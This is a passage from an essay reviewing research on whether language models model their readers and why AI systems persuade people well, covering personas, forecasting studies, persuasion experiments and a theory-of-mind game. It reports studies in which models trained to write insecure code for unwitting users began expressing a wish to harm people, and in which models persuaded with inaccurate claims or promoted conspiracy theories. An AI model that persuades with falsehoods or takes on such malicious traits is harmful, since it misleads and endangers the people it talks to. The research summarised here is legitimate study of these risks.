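Greenblatt's other objection matters more for persuasion. A model can be very good at predicting text and still be bad at writing it. Take a good model and add a token that never occurs in real text. Give this token a probability of 1 percent at every position and scale down the others to make room. The loss rises by only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits per token. But the chance that the token turns up somewhere in 1,000 tokens of generated text is:

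1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99996

The strange token never occurs in real text, so the model could do anything after it without affecting its loss on that text. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that the repetitive loops models sometimes fall into are a real example of the same gap. A model could therefore predict fundraisers' letters almost perfectly, including how the letters suit their readers, and still go wrong when writing a long letter of its own.

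Others go further. According to a reply to the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, Habryka called janus's core thesis wrong, and Turner doubted that it is useful to think of language models as "simulating stuff". In the ordinary sense, a simulation computes how a system changes over time, as a weather program does for the atmosphere. Habryka objects that a model often finds the next token by solving the problem the text poses, without retracing the process that produced the text. For example, it can complete "The capital of France is" without simulating the person who typed it.

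Defenders answer that the text is what changes over time. The model provides the rule for getting from one state of the text to the next, and it need not contain a miniature world. This answer seems right, but it makes the simulator view a weaker claim about what models contain. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. On this weaker reading, talk of simulated writers can't show that a model has a separate representation of their readers, and that question still has to be tested with probes and interventions.

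The psychological version of the claim is easier to test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models don't react as people do to small rewordings that change the meaning of a question. It argues that models can't stand in for people in situations far from their training data. A model could fail in this way and still predict most writers well, because most writers are in situations similar to those in the training data.

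### The assistant as a selected character

A base model can continue a text as almost anyone, but people who use a chatbot nearly always talk to the same character. Marks and colleagues explain this with the *persona selection model*. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example pairs a prompt with a response and is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

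The strictest version of this idea treats post-training as updating probabilities. In the fundraising example, the seasoned fundraiser is about three times as likely as the clumsy one to write a letter that says what the money buys (0.73 against 0.24). After three such letters, the probability of the seasoned fundraiser rises from 50 to 97 percent, and the model would then write for doubtful strangers without any hint in the prompt. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

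The best evidence for selection comes from training that has unexpected side effects. When researchers train a model to give insecure code to users who asked for ordinary code, it also starts to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same responses doesn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is just following instructions.

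The selected character seems to draw on human ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that separates the default Assistant from other characters and roughly matches the main way the characters differ from one another. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in base models, where it appears to represent people who resemble the Assistant. They also report that the Assistant lies close to helpful professionals. The Assistant's habits toward users may therefore come partly from how consultants and teachers write to clients and students.

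Besides selecting among characters the model already has, post-training may build new habits of addressing readers that no human writer had. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits. Many were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, that probably didn't belong to any character the model already had.

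*Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that features associated with the Assistant stay active to varying degrees when a small Gemma model plays assigned roles. An assistant asked to write as a clumsy fundraiser will probably produce the Assistant's idea of one, while a base model draws more directly on what clumsy fundraisers have written.

### A user in the reader's place

In a chat, the writer is more or less fixed and the reader is a real person. The formula becomes:

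p(reply | conversation) ≈ Σ_r p(r | conversation) × p(reply | Assistant, r, conversation)

Now r stands for what the user may be like, and the user's messages are evidence about it. If the Assistant misjudges what the user knows, the user can say so. This makes the Assistant closer to Ong's storyteller than to his writer, although the model still relies on an estimate of the user.

When the user asks for a letter to donors, the donors are again imagined readers, since they take no part in the conversation. The user decides whether the draft is good. The people who compare answers during post-training also judge such letters without being the donors. They can reward a letter for seeming persuasive to them, but they usually can't see whether anyone donated.

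Post-training also changes how the model treats its own text. G. and Lindsey measured Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's uncertainty about each next token and found a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. When a prompt leaves the topic open, post-trained models, unlike base models, have also largely settled on a topic before their first word. In the game of 20 questions, by contrast, the chatbot never picks an object. G. and Lindsey describe the change as a shift from simulating a character toward acting as one. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that the writing such models recognize as their own is mainly the Assistant's.

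The distinction between role play and real action matters less once the character does things in the world. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan observes that little separates the two when an assistant makes plans for a user and carries them out by buying things or sending emails. A persuasive email has the same effect on its recipient whether or not the assistant is playing a part.

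The Assistant's preferences seem to affect what a model predicts the user will say, as well as what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which the user promises to flip a coin, then ask a probability question about dice if it lands heads or request a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about one half.

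Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on openly available models with 400 prompts, varying the order of the tasks and which side of the coin each was assigned. Base models stayed close to 50 percent. After post-training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless result a 54 percent probability and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it 83 percent. Within each model, the harmful tasks the Assistant disliked most when asked directly tended to produce the largest bias.

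Developers normally compute the post-training loss only on the Assistant's words, so the model isn't directly trained to predict what users say. If it had learned about users indirectly, from the requests in its safety training, it should have expected the harmful task more often, because many of those requests are harmful. Nguyen also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to give reckless advice about sports or money in answer to harmless questions, and these favored the harmful task. The bias therefore seems to depend on the Assistant's character rather than on any evidence about users.

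In one version of OLMo, the bias appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat answers. A parallel version trained on pairs of stronger and weaker reasoning never developed it. So the bias comes from a particular kind of post-training, not from next-token prediction on human text. A coin flip is very different from a reader's beliefs or feelings, but a persuader with the same bias would expect readers to want what the persuader wants.

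## How well models predict the reactions of real readers

Human writers misjudge readers too, and a model that learns from their text learns from their mistakes.

### How writers misjudge readers

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers can tell when listeners understand them. Schonwald's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University of Chicago news report, describes the experiment. In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read 16 ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey one meaning of each. One was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous but thought their intonation would make the meaning clear.

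Listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the time. Schonwlad also gives two error rates for the speakers: 46 percent for thinking they had succeeded when they hadn't, and 12 percent for thinking they had failed when they hadn't. The report is unclear about what these are percentages of. They fit the overall figure best if the first is a share of the misunderstood sentences and the second a share of the understood ones. The share of sentences that speakers thought they had got across would then be:

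0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.72

The true share was 0.61.

Writers can't watch their audience, as Ong pointed out, and they can't use intonation either. Kruger, Epley and colleagues found in five experiments that people overestimate how well they communicate by email (*Egocentrism over e-mail*, 2005). Vickers describes one of the experiments in an article for the American Management Association. Thirty pairs of students sent each other serious and sarcastic statements. Recipients could tell which were sarcastic 73 percent of the time from a voice recording but only 56 percent of the time from an email, which was no better than chance. The senders were confident anyway, partly because writers "hear" the tone they intend.

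A model trained on these emails would learn to write sarcasm as the senders wrote it, without the cue that recipients needed. Replies such as "Wait, are you serious?" could correct this. But Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood, and confident readers have no reason to ask, so many misunderstandings never show up in text.

In a second experiment, people who knew what the speaker meant listened to recordings and guessed what the listener had understood. They didn't systematically overestimate how well the speaker had been understood. A base model is in a similar position, because it predicts conversations it isn't part of. So it needn't be as overconfident as the writers it learns from, but only a comparison with real readers can show how accurate it is.

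### Forecasting average reactions

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, then ask everyone the same question. The effect of a message is a difference between averages:

effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 social science experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants in total. They gave GPT-4 a description of a person, a message and a survey question, and asked it to answer as that person would. They then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

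"Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models" tested whether GPT-4 could predict how people's responses would change in survey experiments, many of which had participants read a short text. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. It can't just have memorized the results, because the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in its training data. Because GPT-4 is post-trained, this doesn't show how much of the skill came from next-token prediction.

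The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, uses a slightly different archive of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was again about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, but it overestimated the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, writes that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

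A correlation can't detect when a model overestimates every effect by the same factor. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. A campaign could still use these predictions to pick the best message, but it might badly misjudge whether that message was worth sending.

The *Nature* paper also covers 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions. The correlations were lower for the 606 effects in these studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One possible reason is that the interventions in a megastudy often have the same goal. Ranking ten serious attempts to get people vaccinated is harder than predicting that a strong message about one topic will have more effect than a weak message about another. A persuader usually has the harder task of choosing among messages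 with the same goal.

According to Bickley, combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than either alone, so each must have contained information the other lacked. Bickley also warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts could still help someone find the most effective existing ones.

Other studies report similar success rates for average effects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions. A main effect might be that a letter raises donations on average, and an interaction might be that it raises them among parents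 but not among other people. Personalization depends on interactions, so a model could be good at choosing one letter for everybody and much worse at choosing one for each group.

### Choosing between messages

In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Large Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eight everyday situations, such as a barista hoping for a tip. For each, GPT-4 wrote 30 candidate messages, then compared them two at a time while playing several kinds of audience. The researchers also had 652 people in the UK rate the messages.

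GPT-4 used simulated audiences to choose the better message in each pair, and its choices matched people's average ratings in an average of 59 percent of pairs across eight situations. Guessing would get about 50 percent. The rate was 78 percent when an office worker was sharing secrets to get closer to a coworker, but 41 percent when a young man was looking for matches on a dating app. Still, the messages GPT-4 picked this way scored an average of 6.42 out of 10, compared with 5.60 for messages it wrote directly. The simulated audiences may not account for the whole difference, because GPT-4 had also collected advice before writing the candidate messages.

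Scores like these need a baseline. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, used 330 real tests in which companies had shown some visitors an existing web page and others a new version. The new version had won about 76 percent of the tests in the collection, so a program that always chose it would look quite skilled. Dooskin, whose company sells this kind of prediction, therefore used a measure called Cohen's kappa:

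κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A perfect predictor has a κ of 1, and one with no skill has a κ of about 0. Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the pages from screenshots, scored 0.141. On the tests with statistically significant results, it scored 0.108, which was too close to 0 to rule out chance.

In a follow-up, Dooskin looked at 33 tests on which all of the model's repeated votes agreed. The model was right on 75.8 percent of them, but the new page had won 31 of the 33. The model chose the old page six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the old page won. Its κ was −0.10. The sample was too small to settle whether the model's confident predictions are any good, but it shows that raw accuracy can be a poor measure of predictive skill.

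Dooskin suspects that the model had learned web designers' folk wisdom about what works. Fifteen human experts agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.53) but predicted the real results no better than chance. Similarly, judges that used different models or prompts agreed closely with one another (κ from 0.74 to 0.88) but agreed only weakly with the real results (κ of about 0.2). One unanimous mistake was to prefer an interactive introduction to a plain signup page. This looks a lot like the risk in the Rokia example, where a model learns what professionals believe about readers, including beliefs that are wrong. But signing up on a web page is different from changing one's mind, and it depends on the page's layout as well as its words.

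### One reader instead of many

A model can predict readers' average reaction without predicting how each reader will react, because an average leaves out most of what makes individuals hard to predict. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50 to 54 readers in every hundred. A model could predict that four-point rise exactly without predicting which readers would change their minds, or even how many, since the same rise would result if 4 moved in favor or if 14 moved in favor and 10 against.

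Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested predictions about individuals using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight post-trained models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

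Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was right about 59 percent of the time (κ = 0.178), and GPT-4o-mini, the worst, about 54 percent (κ = 0.079). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged far too many replies successful, whereas GLM-4.7 mostly erred by judging successful replies unsuccessful.

Replies that used words not in the original post persuaded people more often, but the models favored replies that stayed close to its vocabulary. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Like Dooskin's judges, they agreed with one another considerably more than with the people they were meant to predict. Some of the apparent errors may come from the data, since a poster might never read a good reply or might forget to mark it.

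A model might do better if it knew more about the person. A *digital twin* is a model given information about a real individual and told to answer as that individual would. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes the best-known success, by Park and colleagues, who based twins on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 percent of their answers, a twin at that level would match 68 percent of them.

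Other results are less impressive. Gupta (2026) reports on a study which found that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent (*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*). *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with their human counterparts and describes five systematic distortions. These results don't necessarily conflict with Park's. Two hours of conversation will reveal many of a person's settled attitudes, and a twin can repeat these even if it can't predict how a new argument would change them.

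Simulated people also tend to vary less than real ones, as Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves in Silico* notes. Suppose five donors would rate a fundraising letter 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and a model's simulated donors rate it 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Both averages are 5, so the simulation would predict the average perfectly but miss that one donor would hate the letter. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) cites a study in which simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy, so a salesperson who practiced on them would prepare for too few objections.

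Training on real people's answers can improve predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. This brought the best model's predictions 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's answers in studies not used in its training. The gain is relevant to the problem of too little variation because it was measured on the whole distribution rather than just the average. It doesn't show that the model could predict which person would give which answer.

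### Adding what readers did

A training collection might contain a news article but not how many people clicked on its headline, or an advertisement but not how many people bought the product. Even when a web page displays such numbers, developers often remove them as clutter. The researchers who proposed Large Content and Behavior Models in 2023 argued that language models therefore learn messages without their effects. Their remedy was to put the clicks, likes and purchases back into the training data, so that a model learns a second probability alongside the usual one:

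usual training: p(message)

added training: p(what readers do | message, audience)

Ordinary text contains some evidence of its effects on readers, because it includes replies and because selection makes popular writing more common. But a website shows only the headline it kept, without the alternatives that did worse, and readers who ignored that headline don't leave comments.

Jung and An describe an earlier test of this idea called PersuasionBench, in which a model sees two tweets from the same brand and must pick the one with more likes. GPT-4o, given ten examples, was right 60 to 62 percent of the time, while a much smaller model with 13 billion parameters, trained on like counts, was right 76 to 81 percent of the time. However, likes also depend on when a brand posts and whom the website shows the tweet to, so the trained model may have learned about these factors as well as the wording.

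For their own main test, Jung and An avoided this problem by using headlines from Upworthy, a news site that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They trained on the earlier experiments and tested on the later ones. The table gives results on 2,892 pairs of headlines with a statistically significant difference in clicks.

| Method | Picked the more-clicked headline |
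|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base model, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier using word counts, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

In one pair of headlines, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got clicks from 1.20 percent of the people who saw it, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" from 0.27 percent. Opus and the untrained Qwen both chose the Batman headline. The untrained Qwen generally favored headlines with questions, although questions reduced clicks.

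The first row is the most direct evidence here about next-token prediction alone, and its result is barely better than a coin flip. It may understate what the base model has learned, because base models don't reliably answer questions. The trained Qwen's large lead over the word-count classifier suggests that the base model already contained useful information about headlines. It needed the click data to connect that information to what readers do. A bigger model did not make up for the lack of click data, since even a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen trained on clicks beat every leading model that Jung and An prompted without such training.

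Training on behavior helped with some predictions more than others. It added 20 percentage points for predicting which short videos people would like. For predicting clicks on news articles, models with this training only matched a model without it that was given the reader's history. When models had only text, their predictions of how long people would watch a video stayed close to chance.

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of persuasion, because people click on headlines that annoy them and can finish an article without believing any of it. Some persuasion researchers have instead trained models on measured changes in belief, which are closer to what a persuader cares about.

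### Reading times

A model can become less like real readers as it gets better at predicting text. Oh and Linzen (2026) describe such a case in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*.

People read predictable words faster. Psychologists measure this by tracking readers' eyes, or by having people press a key to reveal each word. They can then test whether a language model's surprise at a word helps explain how long people spend on it. A simple version of the calculation is:

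reading time = a + b × word length + c × surprise

The researchers choose a, b and c to fit the data. If including the model's surprise makes the fit much better, the words the model gave a low probability are mostly the ones that slow people down.

In early studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the reverse. Oh and Linzen show that as models get better at predicting words, their fit to reading times improves up to a point and then gets worse. They find this in two datasets, one from people reading articles and short stories and the other from people reading newspaper editorials.

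One of their examples is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2, while a typical reader's expectation amounts to 1/256. The word's surprisal is then one bit using the model's probability and eight bits using the reader's. If each bit adds 3 milliseconds of reading time, the predicted delay based on the model is 3 milliseconds, but the reader slows down by 24 milliseconds.

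Oh and Linzen's explanation is that the models remember too much. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Models also have nearly perfect recall of the text in front of them. A reader of a long Russian novel may forget a minor character, but a transformer can retrieve the name from thousands of words earlier. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered every word.

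Models have too little trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat", where most people stumble because they first read "man" as a noun. One possible explanation is that models remember more of what they have read than people do. Consistent with this, models fit reading times better when researchers train them on less text or let them see only the last few words. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary reading material, not from experiments designed to test memory.

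These results show that a better text predictor can be a worse model of a reader's word-by-word expectations. They don't measure what readers believe or feel. Someone might read "Your gift will save a life" quickly because the words are predictable, and still not believe it.

These results also don't show that better predictors contain less information about readers. The probability a model gives "Tupelo" is its own prediction of the text, not its estimate of what a reader would predict. A model could give "Tupelo" a probability near 1 and also represent the fact that many readers don't know where Elvis was born. Explaining something well requires keeping the model's own predictions separate from the reader's, which most models failed to do in the game with the nurse and the gardener.

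How much knowledge is too much depends on the reader. Oh and Linzen cite a study in which training models on some specialist text, such as biology and physics textbooks, made them better at predicting how people with that expertise read. Past some point, more of this training made the predictions worse again.

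## Whether modeling readers explains why AI persuades

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. A good model of the listener could explain this, but so could having many facts and typing them quickly. If listener modeling is the reason, telling an AI system about the person it is talking to should make it much more persuasive. A system without that information should ask for it before arguing, and strategies built around the listener's values and feelings should work better than just supplying facts.

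### Knowing the listener

*Personalization* means fitting a message to information about the person receiving it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personalization in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation.

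The simplest form of personalization included the person's starting rating and their written reasons for it in the model's prompt. The researchers also trained models on conversations labeled with this information and nine other details, such as age, gender and party. In a third version, a separate model used the same details to choose among possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

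That is much less than the reader-modeling explanation would suggest. But the models without this information could still read what the person wrote during the conversation. If someone complains about their rent in their first message, telling the model in advance that they worry about housing adds little. So the result shows that extra personal data adds little, but not that models ignore the listener.

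Another 2025 study, by Salvi and colleagues, found more support for personalization. People debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent was given basic facts about them, such as their age and politics. GPT-4 clearly outperformed human debaters when it had these facts, but its lead was unclear when it lacked them. This is limited evidence that the facts helped, because GPT-4 could have a clear lead in one condition and an unclear lead in the other even if its performance barely differed between them. With 900 participants, the study was also much smaller than Hackenburg's experiments, which could measure a small benefit far more precisely.

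Argyle (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and found that neither tailoring messages nor letting people interact with the AI did much better than a single generic message. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. This could be a sign of reader modeling, since a conversation lets a model adapt to its listener. But it also lets the model say far more than fits in 200 words.

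### Facts against psychology

Hackenburg and colleagues compared strategies by randomly giving the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion 2.29 points more than the basic prompt did. The second-best prompt moved opinion 1.37 points more than the basic one.

Two strategies that depend heavily on the listener did worse than the basic prompt. *Moral reframing* means arguing for a policy from values the listener already holds, such as defending environmental rules to a patriot as protection of the homeland. *Deep canvassing* means asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judging. These results may partly reflect how well the models carried out the strategies, since a model could be bad at deep canvassing even if deep canvassing works.

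The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure called *claim density*. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

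The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The information prompt made GPT-4o more persuasive even though its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. But when the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

The information prompt doesn't reliably make models more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same prompt in an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage with 12,988 participants. Averaged over four models, it was no better than a plain request to persuade. On immigration, it raised the share of supporters by 19.6 percentage points, while the plain prompt raised it by 21.0. GPT-4.1 did considerably worse with the information prompt. All four models typically wrote about 614 words per conversation, compared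 with the participant's 68, so the plain prompt may already have drawn out plenty of facts.

Evidence from conspiracy theories suggests that persuasion depends partly on how many usable claims a model has. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could move belief substantially in either direction. When the researchers told them to provide only accurate information, they became much less able to promote conspiracies. Under this instruction, a model could still adapt to the participant's worries and feelings, but it would have far fewer claims to support a false theory.

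### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with increasingly skilled people. In 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people talked with an AI or a human persuader, or had a nonpolitical chat for comparison. In the first study, ordinary recruits moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues by vote and prepared for about eight hours each.

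Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practice against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point in them. They wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance. The AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

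The AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters disappeared when researchers made it write at about a debater's length and speed. Its messages went from 294 words, sent almost instantly, to about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. The constraint also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were, and how much they had learned, fell by nearly 12 points, while their sense of feeling understood fell by 6.8. If the AI's advantage came mainly from understanding people better, it should have kept more of that advantage in short messages.

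Across 13 conditions, with people and AI together, the number of claims predicted average persuasiveness with an R² of 0.89. The fit is very close, but it is based on 13 averages and doesn't show that claims alone caused the differences. The number of claims doesn't easily explain why the debaters and the constrained AI were equally persuasive. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, so the debaters must have gone from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5, while the AI made 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims or persuaded people by other means.

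Another possible cause, unrelated to the AI's skill, is that people argue less when they know they are talking with an AI. In the studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone talked with a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking with a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought of an AI's opinion as fixed, so they presumably saw little point in arguing with it.

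Hackenburg's participants weren't told what they were talking to, but a 294-word reply in under a second strongly suggests an AI. Listeners rated the constrained AI as more humanlike. The AI could therefore have become less persuasive when it slowed down partly because it was harder to recognize as a machine.

The researchers also tested whether the AI would also outperform people at raising money. The AI and 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the charity behind the Rokia appeal. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

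This result fits the idea that AI is good at anticipating how donors will react, but the researchers did some of that work for it. They instructed the AI to explain concretely what each donation would achieve, because earlier research had found that this gets people to act. They also cite evidence that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions. Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven strategies they were asked about, including appeals to emotion. The biggest difference was in helping them plan how to act, though people who have just been convinced may rate everything highly.

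### Many claims or a few well-chosen ones

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might persuade the listener a little further, or people might take the sheer number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The third possibility is *coverage*, meaning that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one that suits the listener.

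An AI could make up for much of what it doesn't know about a reader by offering many claims, in the hope that one of them persuades. This is like a doctor prescribing ten drugs without knowing the diagnosis, except that extra claims, unlike extra drugs, have few side effects.

Suppose each claim has a probability q of being one that would change a particular listener's mind, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n claims does so is:

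p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5 percent, 12 claims give a 46 percent chance of success and 37 claims give 85 percent. Someone who makes only five claims needs a q of about 12 percent to match the persuader with 12 claims. These numbers are invented, apart from the 12 and 37, but they show how choosing claims carefully can make up for having fewer of them, and vice versa. They also suggest how debaters with few claims could tie with an AI that made more than twice as many.

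The same formula suggests that personalization might add so little because a model that makes many claims gains less from choosing them to suit the listener. If knowing the listener doubles q to 10 percent, the chance of success with 12 claims rises from 46 to 72 percent, a gain of 26 percentage points. With 37 claims, it rises from 85 to 98 percent, a gain of only 13 points.

If the coverage explanation is right, personal information should help a model more when it has to be brief. Researchers could test this with two versions of an AI, one required to be brief and one not, by giving each version information about half of its listeners. If the information helped both versions equally, coverage would be a less likely explanation for the small effect of personalization.

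Coverage depends on listeners noticing the claim that suits them and not being put off by the rest. It seems to have worked in these experiments, where participants were paid and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. It would probably work less well on someone glancing at a fundraising letter.

### Asking before arguing

In MindGames, the persuasion game that Moore and colleagues use to test planning theory of mind, a persuader who reveals everything loses. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals and knows all nine of their effects, four of which the target doesn't know. The persuader wins by revealing the right two and keeping quiet about others.

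In one game about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The table shows a simplified version of the game, with some invented effects. An asterisk marks an effect the target doesn't know about.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Total the target sees | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 2 |
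| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first the target chooses C, which seems to be worth 1 while the others seem worth nothing. If the persuader reveals that A increases speed, A and C tie, and the target sticks with C. If the persuader also reveals that C reduces safety, C drops to 0 and the target switches to A. But if the persuader reveals everything, the target also learns both advantages of B and chooses it.

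A different target might dislike fast development, and praising A for its speed would then backfire. The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the *revealed* version of the game, but has to find out in the *hidden* version. The target in the first experiment was a simple bot, unaffected by flattery or rhetoric, that answered questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully but never volunteered anything.

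Guessing rarely works. Of the nine pieces of information, two are necessary and two are fatal. If a persuader reveals n pieces at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is:

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal pieces, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The probability peaks at 7.5 percent with six pieces.

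| Persuader | Preferences hidden | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People | 29% | 22% |

These are the success rates against the bot, from about 200 games per cell. OpenAI's o3 did much better than people when it was shown the target's mental state, but no better than chance when it wasn't. People did not do very well in either condition, and their success rates were about the same in both.

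In the hidden version, a persuader needs to ask before arguing, but o3 often argued first. In one game, it spent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and increasing public trust. When it finally asked, the bot replied that it disliked both. On average, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 pieces of information, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5.

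Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind, but they also list other possible reasons for its failure. It may have had trouble planning over several steps or tracking who knows what, or it may be poorly suited to a target so unlike a normal conversation partner. An earlier paper on the game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), supports a milder conclusion. It tested o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, on variations of the hidden version. The model normally won about 20 percent of games, but it won 60 percent after seeing one example of a well-played game and 80 percent when it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing at each turn.

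Each variation had only 20 games, but the differences are large. Apparently o1-preview could use information about the target but mostly failed to ask for it. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences wasn't enough. Post-training may have caused this, since people who rate an assistant's answers may prefer ones that get straight to the point. Nobody has tested that explanation here.

#### When the target is a person

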